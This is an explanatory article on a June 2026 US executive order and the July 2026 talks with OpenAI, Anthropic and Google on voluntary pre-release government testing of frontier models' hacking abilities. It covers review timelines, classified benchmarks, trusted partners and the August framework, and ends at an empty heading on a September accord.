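# The July 2026 talks between the US government and AI companies on voluntary release standards for advanced models

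## The executive order behind the talks

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave a group of federal agencies 60 days to work with AI companies to design a voluntary procedure for the government to examine certain new AI models before their release. The resulting talks became public on 1 July, when the Financial Times reported that officials and companies were discussing voluntary release standards.

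An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It cannot impose new duties on private companies unless a statute authorizes it. To see a company's unreleased product, a president therefore needs a new law, authority under an existing one, or the company's consent. The June order relies on the companies' consent.

The executive order concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Only a handful of companies make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A model that writes software well also reads it well, and can find the flaws that let intruders in. A model can therefore become good at hacking even if its developer only meant to make it good at programming. People well outside the AI industry became aware of this in spring 2026 because of one model.

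### Mythos and the alarm of spring 2026

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), first published on 7 April, the company's unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run many firewalls. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the problem. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

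Anthropic gave access to the model only to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before other developers' models caught up. The June order assumes a similar release, in which a small group of defenders gets the model first.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in making its own product sound formidable, so outside tests matter here. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran some of the first. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover requires 32 steps and would take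 a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the takeover, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. A later version, which Anthropic's partners also received, finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The simulated network was an easy target, though, because it had no human defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system.

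The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found clearer evidence of an advance in writing exploits, the code that turns a known flaw into a break-in, than in finding flaws. On a combined index of about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit writing, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had also put up to $100 million of free usage towards the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. In curl, a much-audited code library, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

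The better-supported half of that verdict is probably the more important one for policy. If exploits become quick and cheap to write, attacks will come sooner after a flaw is discovered, and defenders will benefit a good deal from having access to the model some weeks before attackers do.

*Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026) describes an urgent April meeting at the Treasury, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of Wall Street banks about Mythos. "This new Anthropic model is very powerful," Bessent said that month. His early involvement helps to explain why the eventual order gave the Treasury a leading part in testing software, which puzzled many readers.

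### The testing that already existed

The government already had an office for this kind of work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency. CAISI began under President Joe Biden as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025.

CAISI's access to unreleased models rests on agreements with the companies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes the earliest, from August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding giving the institute, now CAISI, access to major new models before and after their public release. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026. NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, adds that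 CAISI had renegotiated the older partnerships to fit new directions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. A department spokesperson told the news site Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic deals were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

These agreements allow CAISI to evaluate a model before its public release, test it again afterwards, and do related research with the developer. Companies often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which makes the tests more useful because evaluators learn little about whether a model can write an exploit if it refuses to try. Staff from other agencies may take part, and the testing may happen in classified settings. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that nobody outside the companies had seen. The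 published description does not give CAISI the power to delay or block a release.

It is harder to judge how thorough these tests were. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who had seen the draft order as saying that earlier reviews by the intelligence agencies and others had involved "a lot of hand holding" from the companies, which largely explained what a model would do. The official said the government now felt ready to test the models on its own. CAISI was also small. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the agency's British counterpart has almost six times its budget and more than three times its staff.

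### Who should lead

CAISI took the page down three days after the May announcement. Reuters confirmed on 11 May that the link no longer worked (*Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, 2026). The Washington Post's sources attributed the removal to "sensitivity" at the White House, according to Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026).

A dispute over which part of the government should judge new models lay behind the order. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) reported that Commerce officials were at odds with national security aides who wanted a larger role for the intelligence agencies, and that one person involved called it a "knife fight". The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House, had proposed a new evaluation centre under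 the director of national intelligence. The intelligence agencies' deep expertise in hacking was a sensible reason to put it there. But Uren pointed out that AI companies also worry about their models helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and is the government's main source of hacking expertise, is not an authority on those weapons.

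A second argument was between Bessent and Cairncross. Officials told Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and critical infrastructure, and that the two men disagreed about who was responsible for what (*Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy*, 2026).

Officials had also not settled how much to compel companies. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) recalls that some had spoken publicly of an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve a medicine before anyone may sell it. Early in May the administration floated a compulsory federal review and then backed away from it. *Trump's big AI order could land as soon as Thursday* (Wendler, Nickel and colleagues, 2026) reported that the review had become voluntary by the night of Tuesday 19 May, when the White House began briefing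 companies on its draft. *Trump AI Executive Order Will Likely Punt on Security Concerns* (Mitchell, 2026) cites people familiar with the draft as saying that it also put off deciding what to do when a test went badly.

### The cancelled signing

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to a ceremony in the Oval Office on Thursday 21 May. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that officials cancelled it about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already in the air. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it."

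Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) traced Trump's change of mind to conversations between Wednesday night and Thursday morning with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and David Sacks, the White House's former AI and crypto adviser. Sacks objected that voluntary review could turn into a licensing requirement and cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cited reports of a more mundane reason, that the top chief executives could not come and planned to send deputies. Both accounts could be true, but Trump's own explanation fits the phone calls better.

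Twelve days later he signed the order in private. The signed text, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is almost word for word the same as the leaked May draft, which Gizmodo printed in full. The draft already included the clause disclaiming any licensing scheme, but it differs from the signed order in two notable ways.

The more visible change is to how long the government can have a model before other organisations receive it. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The lobbying firm BGR and The Record's *White House unveils pared-back AI executive order* both noted that some in the industry had pressed for 14. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, called the cut "a minor win for the tech industry" but thought Sacks had otherwise lost, because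 Trump had signed practically the same document anyway.

The other change gave a cabinet member, the secretary of commerce, a formal role in the process after weeks of fighting between Commerce and the security agencies. The draft required the agencies writing the framework to consult the director of NIST, while the final text requires them to consult the secretary, acting through the director. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine nevertheless called the length of access the only substantive difference between the two versions.

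Commerce still had a junior role, because it advises on the framework while other departments design it. Neither version of the order mentions CAISI, as Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) noted. Davis Wright Tremaine still expected the centre to play a meaningful part, because so much of the government's technical expertise is there. But within weeks, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it had reviewed while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

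### What Section 3 provides

The July talks grew out of the order's Section 3, which is about a page long. Most of the order has little to do with AI companies. Section 2 directs agencies to work on defending the government's own networks, on hiring, and on a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which companies and infrastructure operators can coordinate finding and patching software flaws. Section 4 makes AI-assisted hacking a priority for federal prosecutors.

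The order puts three cabinet members in charge: the secretary of the treasury, the secretary of war (the administration's title for the defence secretary) and the secretary of homeland security. The secretary of war acts through the director of the NSA. The secretary of homeland security acts through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks and helps operators of critical infrastructure protect theirs. The three secretaries must consult the White House chief of staff, through the national cyber director, as well as the president's assistant for science and technology and the secretary of commerce. Other agencies may take part "as appropriate".

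These officials must produce a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. They must also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", the category to which the rest of the section applies. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*, by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that the order contains no other definition of the term. Whether a model is covered depends only on its hacking ability, not on its size, its cost or its usefulness to someone making a biological weapon, although CAISI's own agreements do extend to biological and chemical risks.

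The decision belongs to the director of the NSA, who must first consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the director of CISA and others in the Department of War. It is a little unclear which decision this is, because the sentence "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA" follows one that mentions the threshold, the designation of models and the sharing of assessments with developers. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at Skadden, links it to the threshold and the designation. Senator Ted Budd's June letter (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026) links it to the sharing of assessments. The first reading is more natural, and it means that an intelligence chief sets the threshold, applies it, or does both, using tests that outsiders cannot inspect.

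The other product is the voluntary framework itself, which the agencies must design "with AI developers". It has to let a developer do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners", under terms that protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders;
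- work with the government to choose those trusted partners.

Trusted partners are organisations that receive a covered model before everyone else. The order does not list them, but it gives their purpose as promoting "secure innovation" and strengthening the security of critical infrastructure. Rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities might benefit, since Section 2 mentions them among the operators that should get access to such models where appropriate. The phrase "other trusted partners" implies that the government is also a trusted partner.

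A developer "would be able to" do each item on the list, but faces no penalty for doing none of them. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, therefore describes the order as largely extending what the big developers already did with CAISI to more agencies. That is right about the testing, but the joint choice of early recipients goes further than the published CAISI agreements and gives officials a say in which banks, utilities or security firms get early access.

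The final clause of Section 3, apparently meant to reassure the industry, bars anyone from reading the section as permission to set up a compulsory system of licences, permits or "preclearance" for building or releasing new AI models. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a fact sheet issued with the order, repeats the point. Lennett reads the clause as explicitly forbidding an "FDA for AI", which is a bit stronger than the wording. The clause only stops officials from citing Section 3 as their authority for a licensing scheme. They keep their powers under other laws, such as the export controls that the government applied to Anthropic, and Section 5 expressly leaves agencies' existing legal authority intact. Congress could also still pass a licensing law.

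Under Section 5, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, which also disadvantages developers. A company worried about leaks during a review would therefore need protection from the framework, a contract or some existing law.

### Counting the days

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, which comes before its public release. Many press accounts count from the public release instead, so access can begin weeks earlier than they suggest. Axios wrote of access "up to 30 days before public release", and The Record described a review within 30 days of release to the public.

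Suppose a company plans to give a covered frontier model to a group of banks and power utilities on 1 May 2027 and to put it on general sale on 1 June. The early-access window opens 30 days before 1 May, so the government could have the model from 1 April. Officials would examine it during April, and the banks and utilities would start using it on 1 May to find and patch their own flaws. The public would get it 61 days after the government did. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, as in the press accounts, officials would first see the model on 2 May, a day after the banks did. They could then hardly help choose the early recipients or warn anyone about the model before it left the company. If counted back from 1 May, the May draft's 90 days would have allowed access from 31 January, and the 14 days that some companies wanted would have allowed it from 17 April.

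Thirty days is also a maximum, so a company that offered the government ten days would be within the order's terms. The order sets no interval between the trusted partners' access and general sale. A developer could release the model to everyone a day after its partners received it, or never, as Anthropic at first planned for Mythos Preview. The press shorthand is accurate only when a company skips the partner stage, and in that case the order gives no date from which to count the thirty days.

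Section 3 sets the deadline for the framework at 60 days from the date of the order. The order is dated 2 June, though the Federal Register did not publish it until 5 June, so the deadline is 1 August 2026. Latham & Watkins gives the same date.

By then the agencies had to agree on much that the order does not specify. Davis Wright Tremaine listed some of the gaps: how the government would define a covered frontier model, how it would select trusted partners, and what legal and confidentiality protections a company would have while officials held its unreleased model.

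## The July talks: who took part and what was on the table

The first public account of how the agencies were filling these gaps came on Wednesday 1 July, four weeks into their 60 days. The Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government was in advanced talks with AI companies on voluntary standards for releasing new models, and that an announcement could come as soon as the following week.

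Reuters summarised the story the same day, and Business Recorder's *US in talks with AI companies for voluntary model standards, FT reports* carried a longer version of the wire copy. According to that version, the standards would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could use them in the United States and abroad. Reuters could not confirm the report at the time, and the White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to its requests for comment, which it sent outside office hours. One source did confirm part of the story to Reuters, saying that Google had been talking to the government before releasing advanced coding models and had also joined the broader discussions about industry standards.

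Several other details attributed to the Financial Times come from a single retelling in Chinese. 金融界's *最快下周公布！白宫加速制定AI模型发布标准* (2026), a story on a financial news site, adds that the talks covered the capability threshold for frontier models, the length of a review, and the safety tests that a company must complete before release. It also lists CAISI and the NSA as participants and says US allies might join. These details are believable because they fit the gaps that lawyers had already found in the June order. But a summary in another language is a poor guide to exact wording, and everyone called the scheme voluntary, so the phrase "must complete" is weak evidence that the tests would be mandatory.

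In September, the government reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under the Freedom of Information Act. It then declined to produce key documents about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Most of what the public knows about the July talks therefore comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

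### Who took part

金融界 names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies in the talks, and later reports on the draft framework name the same three.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported a safety framework coordinated by the government, so that future frontier models could be released more widely at a controlled level of risk. OpenAI had an immediate reason to want one, because officials had just asked it to give its new model, GPT-5.6, to a vetted group before everyone else. A voluntary standard would also give its chief executive, Sam Altman, most of what he wanted. He had told Congress earlier in the year that he would prefer funding for testing infrastructure to a formal approval regime, according to The Next Web's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026).

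Anthropic said it would work with the government and industry partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, towards common standards for evaluating and releasing models, according to 金融界. This statement is the only reported mention of a role for Amazon and Microsoft, and it does not establish that either company negotiated anything. Both had a stake in the outcome because they sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services and would have to apply any rule about which customers may use them. Microsoft had also signed its own testing agreement with CAISI in May.

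Google said the least in public. Its known conversations with officials covered both the coding models it was preparing to release and the general standards.

On the government's side, the work seems to have moved away from the departments that the June order put in charge. The order made the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, only a channel for consulting the White House, but by mid-July his office was sending the draft to companies. 高 (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, reported in early August that Cairncross, Bessent and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, were leading the work together. The White House had not put any one official or department in overall charge. Cairncross and Bessent had argued in the spring about pace and responsibilities, and Lutnick's department had been fighting the security agencies for influence, so the arrangement may have been meant as much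 to pause these disputes as to organize the work.

Reports give little detail about the roles of CAISI and the NSA. 金融界 reports that both helped coordinate the talks and are likely to be important later in setting the standards and overseeing their use. No account attributes a particular proposal to either. CAISI took part even though the June order does not mention it, apparently because the agencies found that they could not design a testing scheme without the office that had been doing most of the testing.

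### One process in place of several

In June the government had handled each new model differently. It put export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and lifted them on 30 June, the day before the Financial Times story. It asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, and it held talks with Google before release. A company preparing a model that summer could not have predicted from these cases which office would contact it, what that office would ask for or how long the process would take.

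The Next Web interpreted the talks as an attempt to turn this patchwork into a standard process with defined benchmarks, and the statements from OpenAI and Anthropic support that reading. A common process would let companies plan launch dates, give rivals some assurance that officials were treating them alike, and spare officials from improvising under pressure. It might not change the substance of the reviews. The Next Web acknowledged that the standards might only formalize the ad hoc reviews already under way.

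The government's other reported motive was to keep advanced models from helping foreign adversaries. The Reuters summary refers to possible misuse by "military intelligence" in China, Russia or other countries of concern, while The Next Web uses the broader phrase "military or intelligence services". A hostile state could, for example, use an American model to find and exploit flaws in American networks.

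This worry is in tension with the purpose of early access in the June order. The government should want a capable model to reach many defenders quickly, so that they can protect banks, hospitals and utilities from AI-assisted hacking. It should also want to keep the model from Chinese and Russian intelligence, which is a reason to limit access, because a spy could penetrate or impersonate any organisation that receives it. A review before release can serve both aims for a few weeks, but then someone has to decide how widely to share the model, and most of the items discussed in July related to that decision.

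### Which models count, and by what test

The June order covered a model if the director of the NSA decided that its hacking ability passed a threshold, but the order did not specify the threshold.

A fixed score would be simple to apply, but it would go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview, released in April, was about seven months ahead of the trend. If the agencies had set the threshold at that model's level, ordinary progress would have reached it around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 on Epoch's wider range. After that, the government would be reviewing nearly every new frontier model, including models no more dangerous than ones already on sale.

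The alternative is a moving threshold that covers only the most advanced models at the time. This limits the number of reviews, but it makes a developer's obligations depend on what its competitors have built, including models they have not announced. A model in second place might also go unreviewed even if it is far better at hacking than last year's leader. The agencies seem to have chosen something like this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the finished definition referred to "state-of-the-art" capabilities without clearly saying what those were.

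The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* objects to the NSA director both setting the standard and judging whether a model meets it, with no outside validation. This flaw is tolerable if the scheme is truly voluntary, because a developer that thinks the director is wrong can decline to hand over the model, but it becomes serious if declining would significantly harm the developer.

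Choosing the benchmarks was a separate problem because hacking ability covers at least three skills: finding flaws, writing the code that exploits them, and moving through a whole network to take control of it. A model can be further ahead in one skill than in another, as Epoch found with Mythos Preview, so it could exceed the threshold on a test of exploit writing but not on a test of finding flaws.

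Scores also depend on how many attempts the testers allow and what they count as success. Mythos Preview took over the British institute's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version did so in 6. A rule covering any model that succeeds at least once in ten attempts would include both versions, but a rule requiring success in more than half would include only the later one. The second rule would have missed Mythos Preview in April, even though an attacker can usually try ten times.

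Another question was who could see the tests. The June order classifies the benchmarking process, and there is a decent case for that. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) observes that publishing detailed offensive tests could give attackers a way to measure and improve their own systems. It also points out that secrecy leaves customers, smaller developers and researchers unable to judge whether officials apply the rules consistently. Big developers are affected too, because engineers who cannot see the tests cannot tell during training how close a model is to the threshold. They have to ask the government, which the order allows them to do. The companies in the talks therefore had to consider how early to ask and how much to reveal about an unfinished product.

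### How long a review lasts and what comes before it

The order set a 30-day limit, but the negotiators still had to decide when the 30 days start, what happens if the testers need more time, and whether a developer who changes the model partway through must submit it again. Developers commonly adjust a model until shortly before launch, so the version officials test in the first week may differ slightly from the one customers get.

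Even a single week mattered to both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which would have made an unexplained delay to a flagship product awkward. The government had a small testing centre, and several agencies wanted time with each model.

The only change the companies are known to have won concerns this item. Campus Technology, citing Politico, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to keep running A/B tests during development without government interference, and that the White House agreed. In an A/B test, a developer gives two versions of a product to different groups of users and compares the results. If each version counted as a new model with its own 30-day review, a company that tried a new version every week would have four or five under review at any time, and the tests would no longer be a quick way to find out what works.

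The request was reasonable, but an A/B test gives real users an unreleased version. If that version were the first to pass the hacking threshold, some members of the public might use it before the government or the trusted partners had seen it. The reports do not describe any limit on the size of these tests or on the versions a company may include. The text may have excluded from such tests any model that the developer had reason to think was covered, which would have been sensible.

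The next item, the tests a company should complete before release, appears only in 金融界's retelling. The June order provides for the government to examine a model but does not ask the developer to run any tests of its own, so a list of required tests would have gone beyond the order.

Testing by developers appeals to officials because a developer knows its model best and can start testing months earlier. But the companies test in different ways, and results are hard to compare unless everyone agrees on the tasks, the number of attempts and the amount of computing power. If the tasks are classified, only staff with security clearances can run them. The agencies would also have to decide whether the tests should be limited to hacking, as the order is, or also cover biological and chemical weapons, which CAISI's agreements with the companies already include. No public account of the July talks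 explains how the negotiators dealt with any of these issues.

### Access at home and abroad

Under the June order, the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together, but the order sets no criteria for choosing them. A large bank with a skilled security team can make good use of an early model and guard it well, while a rural hospital may need the help more but be much worse at keeping intruders out. Early access is also commercially valuable, so a firm left off the list could fairly complain that the government had helped its competitor.

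Access for foreign customers was an even harder issue. According to the Reuters summary, the standards would clarify it, among other matters, but Section 3 of the order has no rule on it. American AI companies sell to businesses worldwide, mostly over the internet, and a customer's stated location is weak evidence of who is actually using the model. A loose rule would mainly inconvenience honest customers, but one strict enough to stop a determined intelligence service would shut out many ordinary businesses.

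*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the order and the export controls on Anthropic were moving the question of who may use these models out of open politics and into the narrower field of national security. The July talks support that reading, at least on procedure, since a few officials and three companies were discussing access for the rest of the world, with no known involvement from the foreign customers or their governments.

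The least developed item was whether allied countries would join. 金融界 reports only that the framework might extend to allies and become a basis for coordination between countries. An allied government that joined might test models alongside the Americans, as Britain's institute was well able to do. It might get early access to models for its own banks and power companies, or just adopt the same standards at home.

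The classified benchmark is an obstacle to each version. The United States shares a good deal of intelligence with a few close allies, but many of the countries where American AI companies do business are not among them. Leaving allies out also creates problems, because their networks run much of the same software and American companies depend on some of those networks. Altman had called for a single global framework for measuring capabilities and managing risks. The allies were still waiting in August, when Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) listed those outside the process among the parties that did not know how the administration would carry out its policy.

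### From "next week" to nearly final

The week of 6 July passed without the expected announcement. Trump had said a few days earlier that AI needed guardrails, but as few as possible. News came on 8 July that OpenAI could deploy GPT-5.6 in full, so the government was still clearing models one at a time while it worked on the common process. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed on 10 July that the companies and the government were publicly praising each other's cooperation, which hid a scramble behind the scenes.

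杨, in *报道：特朗普政府即将敲定AI自愿监管框架*, recalls an 18 July report that Bessent was helping to draft a rival proposal for an independent AI regulator. It would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which the American securities industry funds and runs much of its own supervision. The new regulator would also be funded by the industry and would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and technology and finance companies would help write its safety standards. Bessent was also one of the leaders of the voluntary framework, so he may have seen it as a first step. By 22 July the outlet was reporting in its headlines that the framework would arrive within weeks and that Altman was preparing to brief officials on OpenAI's next model.

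The most concrete account of the talks came in late July from The Information, which cited three people familiar with them. According to 杨's retelling, the Office of the National Cyber Director had sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about two weeks earlier, and the three companies had returned their edits jointly. The draft would then date from about mid-July, after the week in which the Financial Times' sources had expected an announcement. There may have been earlier drafts, but more likely those sources were optimistic, and "advanced talks" meant that the parties agreed on an outline.

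The three companies responded jointly even though, according to 高, they want quite different things from government in the long run. OpenAI wants a single national standard set by Congress, Anthropic wants compulsory testing with a power to block dangerous releases, and Google wants an industry-backed body under federal supervision to check voluntary audits. Their edits probably kept to practical matters where their interests matched, such as the request about A/B tests. The reports describe officials writing the text and the companies commenting on it, which is closer to a consultation than a negotiation.

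Accounts differ on whether the companies had seen the text. Semafor reported on 4 August, before a White House briefing that day, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had yet to see the framework's details. But Politico had also reported the draft and the edits, which Fortune (2026) dates to late July. The simplest reading that fits both reports is that three companies had seen a draft and none had seen the final version. It is less clear how widely the administration consulted beyond those three. A White House official told Axios, in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), that it was engaging with "many more" industry partners than the three, but did not say when that had begun.

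Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, reported on 29 July, three days before the deadline, that the framework was close to final. She listed three open questions: the exact review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary. The first two had been under discussion since the start of the month. The negotiators may have answered them privately by then, so the last column of the table below lists only what was still publicly unsettled at the end of July.

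| Item | What the June order had fixed | What July left open |
|---|---|---|
| When a model counts as frontier | Hacking ability above a threshold; the NSA director decides | Where the threshold lies, and whether it moves as models improve |
| Which benchmarks apply | A classified process that measures hacking ability | Which skills to test, how many attempts to allow, and what developers may see |
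| How long a review lasts | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | When the clock starts, and what happens if the model changes or the tests run over |
| Which tests a company completes first | Nothing; the order provides only for government access | Whether there would be a list at all, and whether it would go beyond hacking |
| Who gets access in the US and abroad | Developer and government choose trusted partners together | Criteria for choosing partners, and any rule for foreign customers |
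| Whether allied countries join | No role for allied governments in Section 3 | Whether allies would test models, receive them early or adopt the same standards |

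## What the talks led to: the August framework and the September accord

The agencies' 60 days ended on Saturday 1 August. In *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 3 August), a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was finished and that the administration would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details of its contents. A White House official told Semafor that the work had met the deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would begin to use it.

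On the day of the meeting, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework's text. Five weeks later, it still had not, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What the August framework contains, and who says so

Officials have confirmed little beyond the framework's existence. Most press accounts of its contents relied on anonymous sources or on the June order, which reporters sometimes described as if it were the framework.

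| Claim about the August framework | Basis |
|---|---|
| The agencies finished it by 1 August | White House officials, to Semafor and CBS News |
| Companies take part voluntarily | White House officials, and the June order |
| Open-source and open-weight models are exempt | Three unnamed people, to Politico |
| It refers to "state-of-the-art" capabilities without clearly defining them | An Axios report in August |
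| Developers can keep running A/B tests without interference | A Politico report on the July draft |
| The government can have a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners | Inferred from the June order |
| The director of the NSA decides which models count, using classified tests | Inferred from the June order |
| The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together | Inferred from the June order |

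The inferences in the last three rows are fairly safe, because the president had told the agencies to include these things and they had little reason to defy him. But the agencies could still choose many of the details, and press summaries are an unreliable source for those. For instance, SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026) says companies give the government access "at least 30 days" before public release, while the June order makes 30 days the maximum. The wording is more likely a slip than a change in policy, because making 30 days the minimum would have been a big change and SiliconANGLE does not present it as one.

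The August reports help with only one of the six items unsettled at the end of July, the question of which models count. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy, who said it would focus on the top products of American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic and would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model.

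There are practical reasons for the exemption. Open models were less capable than the best American ones, and many came from Chinese developers, who would be unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. But a developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them, so a check before release matters more for an open model than for one a company runs on its own computers and can switch off.

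The exemption may matter little for now. If the framework covers only state-of-the-art models, an open model that trails the leaders would not be reviewed anyway. The exemption would matter if an open model caught up, because that model could be as good at hacking as any the government reviews and still be released without review.

### The meeting of 4 August

Reports differ slightly on who came to the White House on 4 August. Forlini's sources listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. SiliconANGLE named Google instead of Microsoft and did not mention smaller companies. Neither list seems complete, so all six large companies probably attended. The smaller companies remain unnamed. Neither list includes xAI, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models.

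The three companies that had commented on the July draft had apparently not seen the final text before the meeting. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the preview had largely left out developers of open models, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the government to publish the text.

The companies may not have agreed to anything on 4 August. None of the accounts mentions a signature or a joint statement, and Dahlkamp and colleagues write that the companies sent "staffers", which suggests a briefing more than a ceremony. In a blog post, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, committed the company to very little. He welcomed the administration's expected action and hoped for "defined criteria, timelines" and a process that would let companies deploy models safely and quickly.

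The companies may have had nothing to sign. Under the June order, a developer takes part by asking whether a model is covered and then handing it over, and it can decide separately for each model. A company could leave the meeting without agreeing or refusing, and decide when its next model was ready. Semafor pointed out that firms that had not attended the meeting would have to decide whether to opt in to a process whose terms they had not seen.

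Forlini also reported that the companies had come to review the "current draft", and that it was unclear whether the framework was final. This does not quite fit what officials had said the day before. Perhaps the agencies had finished the document the order required by 1 August but were still willing to adjust it. Semafor reported that the invitations mentioned a further event without describing it, and Forlini's sources said that people at the meeting suggested one again.

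The best evidence that companies went on to take part is an October report, *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). Citing unnamed sources, Curi reported that the government had used its voluntary reviews for top models from Anthropic, OpenAI "and now Google". She added that the Commerce Department manages the reviews, which is surprising because the June order gave Commerce only an advisory role. The work may have gone to Commerce because its office CAISI was able to do it.

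These reviews might not have resulted from the August framework. The government had examined models from all three companies before the framework existed, including Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber, which Google said on 21 July it had given to officials before release. Semafor had expected the framework to mirror such evaluations. If it does, an outsider would struggle to distinguish a review under the framework from one under CAISI's older agreements, and the July talks may have changed the formal arrangements more than the testing itself.

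### The accord of 29 September

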